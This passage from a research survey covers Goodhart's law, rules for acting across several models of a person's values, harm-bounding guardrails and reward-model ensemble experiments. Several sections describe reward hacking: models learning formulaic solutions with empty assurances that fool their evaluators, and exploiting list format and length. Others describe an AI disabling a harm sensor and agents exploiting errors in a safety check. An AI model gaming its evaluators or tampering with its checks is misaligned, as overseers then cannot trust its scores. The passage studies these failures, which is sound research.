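| Rule, after rescaling | Strange meal | Ordinary meal | Choice |
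|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.28 | 0.63 | Ordinary |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.007 | Strange |
| Median | 0.20 | 0.70 | Ordinary |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 0.04 | 0.42 | Ordinary |

The mean now chooses the ordinary meal, and the minimum, supposedly the cautious rule, chooses the strange one. One model's scores go as high as 1,000, so the 7 it gives the ordinary meal is near the bottom of its range, and the minimum counts only that low rating.

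Another common method rescales each model's ratings so that the worst available option scores 0 and the best scores 1. With only these two meals, each is the worst option under at least one model, so both have a minimum score of 0 and the rule produces a tie. The result also depends on the menu, because adding a third meal that nobody would order can change every model's scale.

In *When Goodharting is optimal*, Armstrong (2019) recommends rescaling because otherwise functions that happen to produce large numbers absorb most of the AI's effort, but acknowledges that every standard method introduces some distortion. A commenter on the post pointed out that when an AI maximizes a weighted average, multiplying one model's scores by a constant has the same effect as changing that model's weight. In the meal example, the rescaling is equivalent to cutting the tenth model's weight from 10% to about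 0.1%. Choosing a scale therefore means deciding how much each model counts, and observing more of the person's meals won't settle that.

### Why Steiner favours caution

For Steiner, averaging makes sense only if one of the ten models is true and nobody knows which. A one-in-ten chance of a meal worth 1,000 would then be an excellent bet. But according to *Goodhart: Endgame*, several models can be acceptable at once. In that case the tenth model cannot turn out to be the true one, so its 10% weight is not a probability.

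Steiner therefore recommends conservatism, either by giving pessimistic models more weight than optimistic ones or by penalizing options on which models disagree. An AI following such a rule has little reason to leave the domain of validity, because a high score under one model no longer makes up for low scores under the others.

This argument removes the usual reason for averaging, but it doesn't justify pessimism, because if no fact makes the mean correct, the same is true of the minimum. Steiner instead bases pessimism on the meta-preference against letting one model's high rating determine the decision. Many people probably share that preference, but nothing in Steiner's account shows that someone who would rather gamble on the tenth model is mistaken.

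### Armstrong's case for a better average

Armstrong had already defended averaging in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, posted in July 2021. He grants that Goodhart's law will always cause trouble if the AI's list of variables leaves out something important. He then supposes that the AI has a complete list but doesn't know which variables matter. The list has three groups: things that may be valuable, conditions that may be necessary for anything to have value (such as the existence of conscious minds), and things that may be disastrous if they fall below zero.

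Each hypothesis picks some variables from each group as the ones that really matter. Its score for a state of the world is

A model's score starts as the sum of the valuable variables it includes, or 0 if any of the necessary conditions it includes fails. The sum of *e*^(−*v*) over the potentially disastrous variables *v* it includes is then subtracted.

The last term is small when *v* is well above zero and grows very quickly as *v* falls below zero. Armstrong compares an AI that maximizes the average of all these scores with one that maximizes the lowest.

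Averaging the candidates is already fairly cautious. Suppose only one of ten conditions is truly necessary, but the AI doesn't know which. If any one of them fails, the average loses a tenth of the value from that group. If a potentially disastrous variable becomes very negative, the exponential penalty soon outweighs everything else, even after the AI divides it by the number of candidates.

Using the minimum means treating all ten conditions as necessary, because if any condition fails, the worst hypothesis is one in which that condition matters. Armstrong imagines a trillion trillion candidate conditions, only one of which matters. An AI that used the minimum would refuse to risk any of them, however much it could gain.

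The minimum does even worse once a condition has already failed. Suppose the valuable things add up to 1,000 and one of the ten conditions doesn't hold, so the average score is 900 and the minimum is 0. An AI that maximizes the expected minimum would accept a trade that reduces the valuable things from 1,000 to 1 in return for a one-in-a-million chance of restoring the failed condition. The trade would reduce the average to about 0.9, but it would raise the expected minimum from 0 to one millionth. There is no limit to how much the AI would give up for that chance, because the minimum stays at 0 however much good there is in the world while the condition fails.

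Armstrong's main, more general argument is that anyone who recommends the minimum should have a reason to expect it to work better, and can use that reason to improve the average instead. The following example uses two models to rate three plans.

| Plan | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average | Minimum | Average of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serve model 1 | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 1.6 |
| Serve model 2 | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 1.6 |
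| Compromise | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2.0 |

The minimum selects the compromise, but the plain average does not. Someone who agrees with the minimum here presumably thinks that falling to zero under either model is much worse than missing a few points near the top. Averaging the square roots of the scores reflects this view and also selects the compromise. Unlike the minimum, it still allows a tiny loss under one model in exchange for a huge gain under the other.

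Armstrong says this argument is "not fully proven" and considers two replies. The first is that the average might go badly wrong in a way nobody has foreseen. This favors the minimum only if the minimum would avoid the same problem, and anyone who could show that could also build the protection into the average. The second is that people may be too clever when they try to write down all their trade-offs, so a crude rule could be safer than a sophisticated one with a hidden mistake. Armstrong leaves this possibility open but still thinks the average is probably safer.

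A commenter on the post gave an example, similar to adversarial Goodhart, in which the worst case deserves more attention. A driver must cross a field where an enemy has placed a limited number of landmines. If the driver can't predict the enemy, averaging over all possible placements is misleading, because the enemy has tried to choose the placement that is worst for the driver.

Armstrong's argument works well against anyone who adopts the minimum without a reason. It is weaker against Steiner. Armstrong's post assumes that certain variables are the important ones and that the AI can't tell which, so the weights in the average are probabilities. If every model is acceptable instead, someone has to say what the weights represent before the AI can calculate an average.

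### The left–right robot

Armstrong argues in a 2019 post that some behaviour that looks like Goodhart's law is the best possible choice. A robot can step left, step right or stay put. One reward function gives it a point for each turn in the left square, and another gives it a point for each turn in the right square. The robot assigns 50.1% probability to the first and 49.9% to the second, and it can't learn more. To maximize expected reward, it goes left and stays there forever, which earns nothing under the second function even though that function is only 0.2 percentage points less likely.

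According to Armstrong, even an AI that cared only about the right square would have agreed to this policy in advance. Before anyone knew the probabilities, each function was equally likely to turn out more probable. Always maximizing the more probable function gives each one half of the possible points on average, while alternating wastes turns in the middle. The AI would object only after learning that the other function was more probable.

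Armstrong suggests that people find the robot's behaviour disturbing because they know things about their own values that these two functions leave out. One is that returns diminish, so a world with twice as much friendship and no fun isn't as good as one with both. If the reward for the next turn in a square falls slowly with the number of turns already spent there (to 1/(log *n* + 1) after *n* turns), and future rewards count for slightly less than present ones, the best policy keeps returning to both squares forever. This holds as long as neither of the two probabilities is zero.

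The robot's decision also depends on which options are available. Suppose a new square is worth 0.7 points under the left function and 0.5 under the right one. Its average is 0.60, compared with 0.50 for the left square, so the robot chooses the compromise. If the new square instead scores 1.5 under the left function and −0.1 under the right one, its average is 0.70, and the robot moves there even though this does harm according to the right function, which it considers slightly less likely.

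In the post, Armstrong concludes that people need not worry too much about Goodhart's law if four conditions hold. The AI must average over the candidate functions instead of following the likeliest one. It must include the right function among the candidates and not penalize it for being complicated. All the functions must be on a common scale, and they must include diminishing returns where people's values have them. Armstrong thinks the second condition is the hardest to ensure. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that the analysis assumes the AI can't gather more information about the reward. When it can, settling on any fixed function is almost always worse than learning first.

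The agreement in advance also depends on only one of the two models being true. Suppose an AI gives the weak-willed model of Ana a weight of 50.1% and the over-dutiful model 49.9%. It will serve her salad every day for the rest of her life. If both models are acceptable, the weights are not the chances that each model is true, so Ana never had an even chance of getting the cake. Diminishing returns could still lead the AI to vary her lunches, but only if the models include them.

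### Demski's objections to averaging

Abram Demski, who researches the theory of rational agents, once thought that Bayesian reasoning, which averages over hypotheses according to their probabilities, could overcome at least the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Demski withdrew the claim in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019).

Demski's first objection is that an average of nearly right functions is itself only nearly right. If strong optimization makes each of them fail, it should eventually make their average fail too, though averaging may increase how much optimization that takes.

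The nail factory example in *All I know is Goodhart* shows that averaging possible goals can leave an AI's behavior unchanged. The proxy, pieces of metal, is the average of nails and the strange goal, so an AI that gives these two goals equal weight behaves as if it considered only the proxy. The same happens whenever errors in opposite directions are equally likely, because they cancel out.

The post's remedy is to tell the AI that maximizing the proxy would be bad for the real goal. This excludes the strange goal and breaks the symmetry. But a commenter pointed out that this tells the AI only about the plan that maximizes the proxy. The AI may find another plan that scores very high on the proxy and is just as harmful.

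Demski also examined what happens if a true utility function exists and is one of those the AI considers. Even if the true function has a substantial weight, the AI can still choose an option that scores 0 under it. Suppose all functions range from 0 to 1, and some option scores 1 under the true function. If the true function has a weight of 0.4 and that option scores 0 under all the others, it averages 0.4. It then loses to an option that scores 0 under the true function and 1 under all the others, which averages 0.6. Only a weight above one half rules this out. With a weight of 0.6, the chosen option must average at least 0.6. The other functions can contribute at most 0.4, so the true function must contribute at least 0.2, which means the option scores at least a third under it.

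Uncertainty encourages compromise only when the available compromises are efficient. In the comments, Demski gave the example of an AI evenly split between wanting paperclips and wanting staples. It might make an object that serves as both, but if that object needs more than twice as much metal as a paperclip, the AI will do better on average by making only paperclips.

The last objection is that the guarantees behind Bayesian methods usually depend on realizability, the assumption that at least one of the hypotheses is true. An AI is a small part of the world it describes, so its hypotheses are bound to be simpler than reality. Without realizability, its beliefs may never settle, and its estimates may stay too high in a way that its own past results would reveal. Demski thinks an AI should at least have calibrated estimates, meaning that nobody could improve them by adjusting all the high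 ones downward. Calibration would help with the regressional mechanism, but it can't protect an AI in extreme situations where the AI has little or no past experience to learn from.

Armstrong made three replies:

- Realizability holds by construction, because Armstrong's research agenda defines a person's utility function as whatever a specified process produces. The right answer is then among the possibilities by definition, provided the set of possibilities is large enough.
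- The AI doesn't have to foresee every future problem. People's meta-preferences are conditional, so it needs only a definition that will recognize a problem as a problem when one arises.
- A true function with a small weight loses everything only if its value is roughly proportional to the resources it receives. If it drops steeply when some key variable is lost, the average also drops, and the AI will protect that variable.

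Demski agreed that this kind of information reduces the problem but doubted that it removes it. Demski also expected a method that doesn't assume realizability to be more robust, partly because people don't exactly have a utility function. Models that fit the same data might have so much in common that it is difficult to satisfy most of them while completely failing one. Demski found this idea promising but not quite enough.

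Armstrong's third reply is the strongest, and the formula with necessary conditions shows how it works. Using the formula requires knowing which variables are fragile, but not how much each one matters. The first reply guarantees less than it seems to, because although a constructed utility function is realizable relative to the process that constructs it, that process can produce different functions from different starting points, as the two end points for Ana showed.

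### Pessimism for an AI that searches hard

Roger Dearnaley's *Approximate Bayesian Reasoning* argues for pessimism while still assuming that options have true values. Unlike an ideal Bayesian, a real AI misses hypotheses, starts from inaccurate probabilities and makes calculation errors. When it compares many options, it is likely to have overestimated the one it ranks highest. Physicists call this the look-elsewhere effect, because anyone who searches enough places will find something that looks remarkable by chance.

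The post proposes subtracting a margin from each estimate before choosing, with the size of the margin based on how many options are under serious consideration. It assumes that errors are independent and normally distributed. Among 40 options, about two estimates will be wrong by two standard deviations or more, and one of them will probably be too high, so the AI should subtract two standard deviations. For 200,000 options, the post recommends subtracting five, although the normal distribution gives about 4.4. The margin grows so slowly with the number of options that a rough count is enough. It would have to grow faster if the errors had heavier tails.

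The correction can change the ranking only because it subtracts more from the less certain estimates. Suppose an AI estimates the value of a familiar meal at 7, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and an exotic one at 9, with a standard deviation of 3. If it found them by comparing 40 meals of similar appeal, it should subtract about two standard deviations from each, which lowers the familiar meal to 6 and the exotic one to 3.

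The ratings in Steiner's example don't show how many options the AI searched. A meal with one rating of 1,000 deserves more suspicion if the AI found it by searching a million recipes than if it was the only other item on the menu. Dearnaley agrees with a standard argument that, for a single bet, it makes no difference whether a probability comes from well-understood randomness or from ignorance. The source does matter when someone chooses among many bets.

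Dearnaley's margin would shrink if an AI learned more about food and became surer of its estimates, but Steiner's caution would remain for as long as acceptable models disagreed, even if the AI knew exactly what each of them implied. Someone could use both, with one correction for errors within each model and another for disagreement between models.

### Worst-case and unanimity rules in decision theory

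Economists have studied similar rules for people who can't assign exact probabilities. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, one urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls, and another contains 100 balls, each red or black, in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn can explain this, because if red had less than an even chance there, black would have more.

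In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that does explain it. A person calculates each option's expected utility under every probability distribution in a set, and judges the option by the lowest result. If someone thinks the second urn might contain anywhere from 40 to 60 red balls, a bet on either colour that pays 100 has a worst-case value of 40, compared with 50 for the first urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms that differ from those of ordinary expected utility mainly in letting people value hedging, so a random mixture of two equally good options can be better than either one.

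The economist Truman Bewley proposed a different rule in 1986. It also starts with a set of distributions, but one option counts as better than another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set. Many pairs of options are then incomparable. Bewley also assumed inertia, meaning that people keep the status quo unless an alternative is better under every distribution.

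Both theories involve one utility function and many probability distributions, whereas Steiner has many models of what a person values. The mathematics still works if we replace the set of distributions with a set of possible weightings of the models. Suppose an AI allows the tenth model in the meal example any weight from 0.1% to 10%, with the other nine sharing the rest equally. The strange meal's average then ranges from about 3 to 101.8, while the ordinary meal's stays at 7. The worst-case rule chooses the ordinary meal. Under Bewley's rule, neither meal is better, so the AI doesn't change what the person was already going to eat.

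Averaging and taking the minimum are the two extremes of the worst-case rule. The rule is a weighted average when the set contains a single weighting, and the minimum over models when it contains every possible weighting, including those that give one model all the weight. An AI can therefore be partly cautious by using a set between these extremes, and the dispute between Armstrong and Steiner is then partly about how wide the set should be. The axioms don't determine that width, so someone still has to choose it.

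If every weighting is allowed, Bewley's rule requires unanimity among the models. It then avoids the rescaling problem, because it compares options within each model and never adds one model's points to another's. This is a major advantage when nobody knows how to convert between the models' units, such as evenings of dancing and moments of sweetness. The rule also resembles Bernheim and Rangel's, which leaves options unranked when a person's choices between them conflict.

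But unanimity depends heavily on what counts as the status quo. If someone already eats the strange meal every day, the AI cannot change it even if a different meal would be better under nine models out of ten, so anyone who controls the starting point determines much of the result. The rule also rejects proposals considered separately that would be an improvement under every model if combined, like the two earlier proposals that were each worth 3 under one model and −1 under the other. With a long list of models, the rule may leave the AI unable to do anything new.

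### Bounding harm instead of ranking plans

An AI can also use caution only to veto plans, and rank the remaining plans in some other way. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to consulting a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the evidence. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows which, and that member may be outvoted on whether an action is harmful. Listening to whichever member predicts the most harm is certain to be safe enough, but it gives too much power to members with implausible theories. The paper proposes considering only the members whose theories are still plausible, and listening to the one who predicts the most harm.

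Suppose four theories predict different chances that an action will cause harm, and the AI rejects any action with more than a 10% chance of harm.

| Theory | Probability given the data | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| C | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.024 |
| D | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.018 |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the products, 5.4%, so an AI that averages would allow the action. In the paper's first method, the AI finds the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's chance of harm. Here that theory is C, which gives a 30% chance of harm, so the AI rejects the action. The paper proves that with enough data, this figure is at least as high as the chance of harm under the true theory. This holds if the observations are independent draws from one unchanging distribution and no two theories make identical predictions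 about them.

The second method drops both assumptions. The AI lists the theories from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the total probability of that theory and all those above it. The bound is the highest chance of harm among the theories it keeps. With α at 0.05, it keeps A, B and C, because D's 0.02 is less than 5% of the total, and the bound is again 30%. With α at 0.01, it also keeps D, and the bound rises to 90%.

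For the bound to hold at all times with probability at least 1 − δ, α must be smaller than δ times the probability the AI initially assigned to the true theory. If that probability was one in ten and the designers want 90% confidence, α must be below 0.01. If it was one in a million, the same confidence requires α to be below one in ten million, and the AI has to take some very unlikely theories into account.

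The researchers tested both methods on a simulated gambling machine with ten levers. Each lever's average payout depended on visible features and on hidden settings that the player could gradually infer. The machine exploded if a single payout exceeded a threshold, so pursuing reward conflicted with safety. Over 10,000 games of up to 25 turns, the second method with α near zero rejected almost every action, so the player rarely died and earned little. With α near one, it rejected few actions and the player often died. At intermediate values, it performed much like a check based on the average chance of harm, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The first method was about as cautious as the second with a low α, although its assumptions didn't hold in this game. The experiment confirms that the bound can prevent harm, but it gives little evidence that the bound balances harm and reward better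 than averaging does.

The second method also helps when observations can't distinguish between theories, which the game doesn't show. Two theories might make the same predictions while everything works normally, even though "harm" means actual harm in one and a sensor recording harm in the other. Until the sensor fails, no observation favours either theory, so their relative probabilities stay as they were at the start. An AI that averages over the theories might give the first too little weight to stop it from disabling the sensor. With a small enough α, the second method keeps both theories for as long as the sensor works. If the first theory counts tampering as harmful, the AI can avoid ever tampering with the sensor.

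The same reasoning applies to models of a person that predict the same behaviour but differ on the person's values. The first method excludes this case by assuming that all theories make different predictions. The second method allows it. An AI using the second method would reject a plan if it was harmful according to any sufficiently plausible model of the person, which is close to what Steiner wants.

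The proof, however, assumes that some theory is true and that the AI gave it some probability at the start, so it has the same weakness Demski found in averaging. If there is no true account of what a person wants, the AI can still apply the veto, but the theorem no longer guarantees anything about the result. Bengio and colleagues also list overcaution as an open problem, since simple theories that fit any amount of data may still label harmless actions as harmful. They leave open how to find the cautious theory quickly enough and how to stop an agent from learning to exploit errors in the check.

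*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) develops the check into a larger design. It proposes a "Scientist AI" that predicts and explains without pursuing goals of its own, and that can act as a guardrail for other AI systems. The Scientist AI would reject actions whose probability of harm crosses a threshold. When only some interpretations of a policy suggest harm, it could point to the safest option.

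In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) argue formally that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that would cause serious harm when used behind a guardrail. The guardrail compares the predicted odds of harm from giving an answer with the odds from withholding it, and withholds the answer if the difference on a logarithmic scale is too large. The argument covers predictors that develop hidden aims, but not honest mistakes due to missing data. Its standard for safety is what an ideal reasoner would conclude from the AI's data, rather than the truth.

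The 2026 paper also limits what the predictor can establish about values. When someone makes a contested moral claim, the predictor's training data record that the person made it, which is true or false even if the claim itself is neither. The argument for the predictor's accuracy covers only statements that are definitely true or false, such as "Ana said she wanted cake." If Steiner is right, "Ana really wants cake" may not be definitely true or false, and a more accurate predictor wouldn't change that.

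A veto also leaves open what the AI should do next. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an agent that uses its uncertainty to recognize when optimization is risky, and then hands control to a trusted mentor. The paper proves that the agent's average shortfall compared with the best mentor shrinks toward zero over time. It also proves that, while optimizing, the agent will not cause any given event with a short description until a mentor has caused one like it. Nobody can run this agent exactly because it relies on a universal prior over possible worlds, and finding a computable approximation is still an open problem. The second guarantee also makes the mentor's conduct the standard for safety, so it no longer protects against an event that a mentor has caused by mistake.

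## Experiments with several learned reward models

Some developers already apply these rules to language models. They train several reward models for the same job, called an ensemble, and treat disagreement among them as a warning sign. Experiments up to late 2026 suggest that an ensemble usually works better than a typical single member. They also show that a strong search can still find bad answers that get high scores from most or all of the models.

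### The gold-model design

Measuring how quality rises and then falls takes many human ratings, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced people with a large "gold" reward model, which had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network). They generated pairs of answers to the same prompt and labelled the one with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized a language model against one of the smaller models, the proxy, and tracked the gold score.

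This design assumes the true target that Steiner rejects. The gold model gives every answer a single score, and the proxy is wrong by definition wherever its score differs. The experiment therefore can't show what happens when two acceptable models of a person disagree.

The experiment can still show whether optimizing one learned model lowers the score under another that agreed with it on ordinary answers. It can also measure how much optimization this takes and whether combining several proxies delays the drop. Some recent experiments instead use mathematics problems and take the correct answer as the target, which is also fixed in advance but undisputed.

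### Recent results

Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained a small language model on school mathematics problems without using the correct answers. They asked an evaluator, also a language model, whether each solution was correct, and based the reward on the probability it gave to "Yes". Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. When they continued training far beyond that point, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The solutions had become formulaic and contained empty assurances that the answer must be right.

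The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators of different model families, one of which was the model in training. The reward rose more smoothly, but accuracy collapsed again because the model learned patterns of reasoning that most of the evaluators scored highly even when the solution was wrong. The average was already somewhat conservative because it used the logarithms of the probabilities, so a single very low score could have reduced the reward considerably. If three evaluators give "Yes" a probability of 0.9 and the fourth gives it 0.01, the plain average is 0.68, but averaging the logarithms is equivalent to 0.29. Outside information worked better, and including the correct answer in the evaluator's instructions for just 1% of the problems prevented most of the collapse.

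Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compared several aggregation rules on the same data. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 test problems, and five judges scored them. The plain mean selected a correct answer for 12 problems, the minimum and a rule that penalized disagreement for 13 each, and the single judge that had done best on separate data for 9. Using five judges instead of one raised the share of correct selections by about 3 percentage points, averaged over all the judges. The test was too small to reveal modest differences between the rules, partly because the language model produced correct answers to few of the problems.

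Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, applied pessimism with a single reward model instead of an ensemble, subtracting a penalty for unfamiliar answers from its score. To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers to school mathematics problems. The second network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so the size of its error serves as the penalty. They used best-of-*n* sampling with up to 512 answers per problem.

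| Percentage of problems solved | School mathematics | Harder mathematics | Varied hard reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone, best number of answers | 79.3 | 11.5 | 17.3 |
| Reward model alone, 512 answers | 71.5 | 8.5 | 1.7 |
| Reward model with penalty, 512 answers | 81.1 | 10.1 | 11.0 |
| Penalty alone, 512 answers | 80.3 | 11.9 | 22.1 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on school mathematics. On the two harder sets, choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model worked best, so using the reward model made results worse there. Measuring unfamiliarity can also catch answers that measuring disagreement misses, because an answer can be unlike anything in the training data even if every reward model scores it highly. But familiar answers aren't always good. In one of the paper's examples, the penalty favoured an answer partly because it followed the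 required format, so some of the gain may come from format rather than better reasoning.

Ensembles do better when their members have different faults. *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) studies systems that fill in missing parts of images. Training with one of the reward models made the pictures too bright, intricate and vivid. An ensemble of different reward models resisted this kind of exploitation and gave the best results across the paper's benchmarks, probably because averaging cancelled some of the individual biases. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why averaging can help. It proves that if a proxy is close to the gold reward on the original model's answers, the improvement from optimizing the proxy carries over to the gold reward.

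### The first ensemble experiments

The earlier work explains why researchers hoped for more. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score first rises and then falls as optimization continues. Let *d* be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original. For best-of-*n* sampling, the change in the gold score follows

*d*(*a* − *bd*),

where *a* and *b* are positive numbers that depend on the proxy. The first term represents the early gains and the second the growing damage. The score peaks when *d* is *a*/(2*b*) and is back where it started when *d* is twice that. For reinforcement learning, the *d* inside the brackets becomes log *d*. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula using data from up to 1,000 answers per prompt, then confirmed its prediction for up to 60,000.

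Larger reward models and more training data led to higher gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence as a smaller one's. Gao and colleagues noted that independent, well-behaved noise alone could not explain the fall in the gold score. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that the original work found no explicit law for the effect of data quantity.

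In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues added ensembles to this design. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and most of their tests used proxies with 44 million. Each ensemble contained five reward models with the same pretrained base and training data. They differed only in their random seed, which set the starting values of the final layer and the order of the data. Because human raters often disagree, the researchers also ran a version with 25% of the gold model's labels reversed.

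They compared the mean with two conservative rules, the minimum and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. In best-of-*n* sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the gold score did not fall under either conservative rule, with clean or noisy labels. It did fall under the mean when the labels were noisy. All three rules improved the final gold score over a single reward model, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones.

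Over-optimization was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning. The conservative rules reduced it but eliminated it only when combined with a small penalty for moving away from the original language model. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which noticeably reduced performance. Coste and colleagues concluded that conservative ensembles can effectively counter over-optimization.

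Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each five times as a reward model, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. Two of the tasks, summarizing posts and answering as a helpful assistant, used real human preferences. The third task was to write summaries that agreed with their source.

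All 25 models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but they often disagreed about which answer was best. On the two preference tasks, when two models with different pretraining scored the same 16 answers to a prompt, their top-scoring answers differed more than half the time. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement. Models with the same pretraining overrated one another's top-scoring answers, so an ensemble of them gave less protection against these errors than one with varied pretraining. In best-of-*n* summarization with the largest proxies, answers chosen by an ensemble with varied pretraining beat the original model's answers 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble that varied only in fine-tuning and 85.3% for a single reward model.

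Even the more varied ensemble failed when its members liked the same bad habits:

- About 8% of the answers in the assistant's preference data were in list form, whether raters had preferred or rejected them. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, the share was roughly 50%.
- Summaries of posts became about twice as long and copied more of the original text.
- Summaries trained for factual consistency became shorter and left out numbers, which made them less likely to contain errors but also less informative.

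Taking the minimum couldn't prevent these failures, because no member gave a low score. The researchers found the minimum worse overall than the other rules they tried, while the plain mean was usually the best or close to it. They suggest that ensembles represent uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad answers, but can be overconfident about answers far from the training data, where all the members make the same mistake.

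The experiment also needed to put the reward models' scores on a common scale. Comparisons between two answers to the same prompt reveal only the difference in their scores, and adding a constant to all of one model's scores for that prompt leaves those differences unchanged. Ranking the answers by their mean score across models still gives the same order, but ranking them by the minimum or median may not. To address this, Eisenstein and colleagues pushed the two scores in each training pair to add up to roughly zero.

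The amount of over-optimization observed in the study depended on the model used to measure it. The main evaluator was a larger reward model trained on the same preference data as the proxies. A separate language model, not trained on those data, measured more over-optimization during reinforcement learning. An evaluator that shares the proxies' errors will therefore make an ensemble look safer than it is.

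### Shared errors and false agreement

Afrin and Shihab show mathematically why agreement can be misleading. Suppose each judge's score is the quality of the answer plus an error that all the judges share and an error of the judge's own. Averaging the scores reduces the individual errors but leaves the shared error unchanged. Disagreement between the judges doesn't reveal the shared error either, because it moves every score equally and so doesn't change the differences between them.

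The example below applies their formulas to panels of equally inaccurate judges. Each judge's total error has a variance of 1.25. In the first panel of five, the shared part of the error has a variance of 1, and in the second, the judges share no error. The last column gives their upper bound on how much the average score overstates the quality of the best-scoring answer out of 1,000, assuming normally distributed errors.

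| Panel | Error variance of the average | Expected disagreement | Bound on overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 1.25 | None | 4.2 |
| Five judges, mostly shared error | 1.05 | 0.20 | 3.8 |
| Five judges, no shared error | 0.25 | 1.00 | 1.9 |

The panel with five times as much disagreement is far more reliable, so anyone who took low disagreement as a sign of safety would choose the wrong panel.

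Afrin and Shihab also prove that nobody can detect a shared error from the judges' scores alone. Suppose all five judges overrate answers in list form by one point. Their scores would be the same if list answers were one point better and the judges had no shared error. Telling these cases apart requires evidence from outside the panel or an extra assumption. This resembles Steiner's complaint about true values, since the data fit more than one division into quality and error. On Steiner's account, the outside evidence could come from another acceptable model of the people concerned.

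More pessimism doesn't help against a shared error. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that one formula connects the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty. The combined score is

−*k* log(average of *e*^(−*r*/*k*)),

where *r* is each model's score and *k* sets the degree of caution. As *k* grows, the result approaches the mean, and as *k* approaches zero, it approaches the minimum. The variance penalty is an approximation that is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

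Suppose eight models score an answer at 1 and two score it at −1. The mean is 0.6, and the formula gives 0.18 when *k* is 1 and −0.84 when *k* is 0.1. But if all ten models score the answer at 1, the result is 1 for every value of *k*. Making the rule more cautious by lowering *k* therefore doesn't lower the score of a bad answer that every model scores equally highly.

One might expect models from different companies to have more varied errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine language models from seven companies on questions about how sentences relate to each other. Each question came with 100 human judgments, and Kohli treated the majority answer as correct. On the main dataset, the average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. If *m* judges have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

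*m* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. For the nine models this is about 2.2, and with the same correlation no number of additional judges could raise it above about 2.6.

The panel of nine models was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, although independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never all be wrong together. The three pairs of models with the most similar errors all came from different companies. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more similar.

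Some of these errors may be reasonable minority readings, because the "correct" answer was whatever most people chose. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was worth only about 2.7 independent judges, so ambiguity doesn't explain the whole problem.

Two other studies found the same pattern on questions with definite answers. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even after the researchers accounted for shared developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the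 time, less than the best single model's 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote didn't always select the correct answer.

These results matter for Steiner's proposal because the members of an ordinary ensemble are not different acceptable models of a person. Five copies that differ only in their random seed are all trained to predict the same ratings. If those ratings record only what Ana picks at the counter, all five may learn that she prefers cake. None of them would then treat that choice as a lapse, as the weak-willed model does, so their agreement is almost no evidence about whether an acceptable model would disagree. Disagreement among the copies is also hard to interpret, since it may come from accidents of training unrelated to her values.

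### Making the models differ

One remedy is to train models to disagree wherever the data allow it, as Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn did in *Diversify and Disambiguate* (2022). First, several predictors learn to fit the same labelled examples while making their predictions on new, unlabelled examples as independent of one another as possible. Then a few labels for the new examples show which predictor to use.

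Armstrong's example of smiles and survey clicks shows how this might apply to values. An ordinary ensemble trained on the AI's early data might consist of five models that all rely on clicks. If the method also had unlabelled records of people who smile but leave before the survey, it would encourage one predictor to rely on smiles and another on clicks, so the two would disagree about those people.

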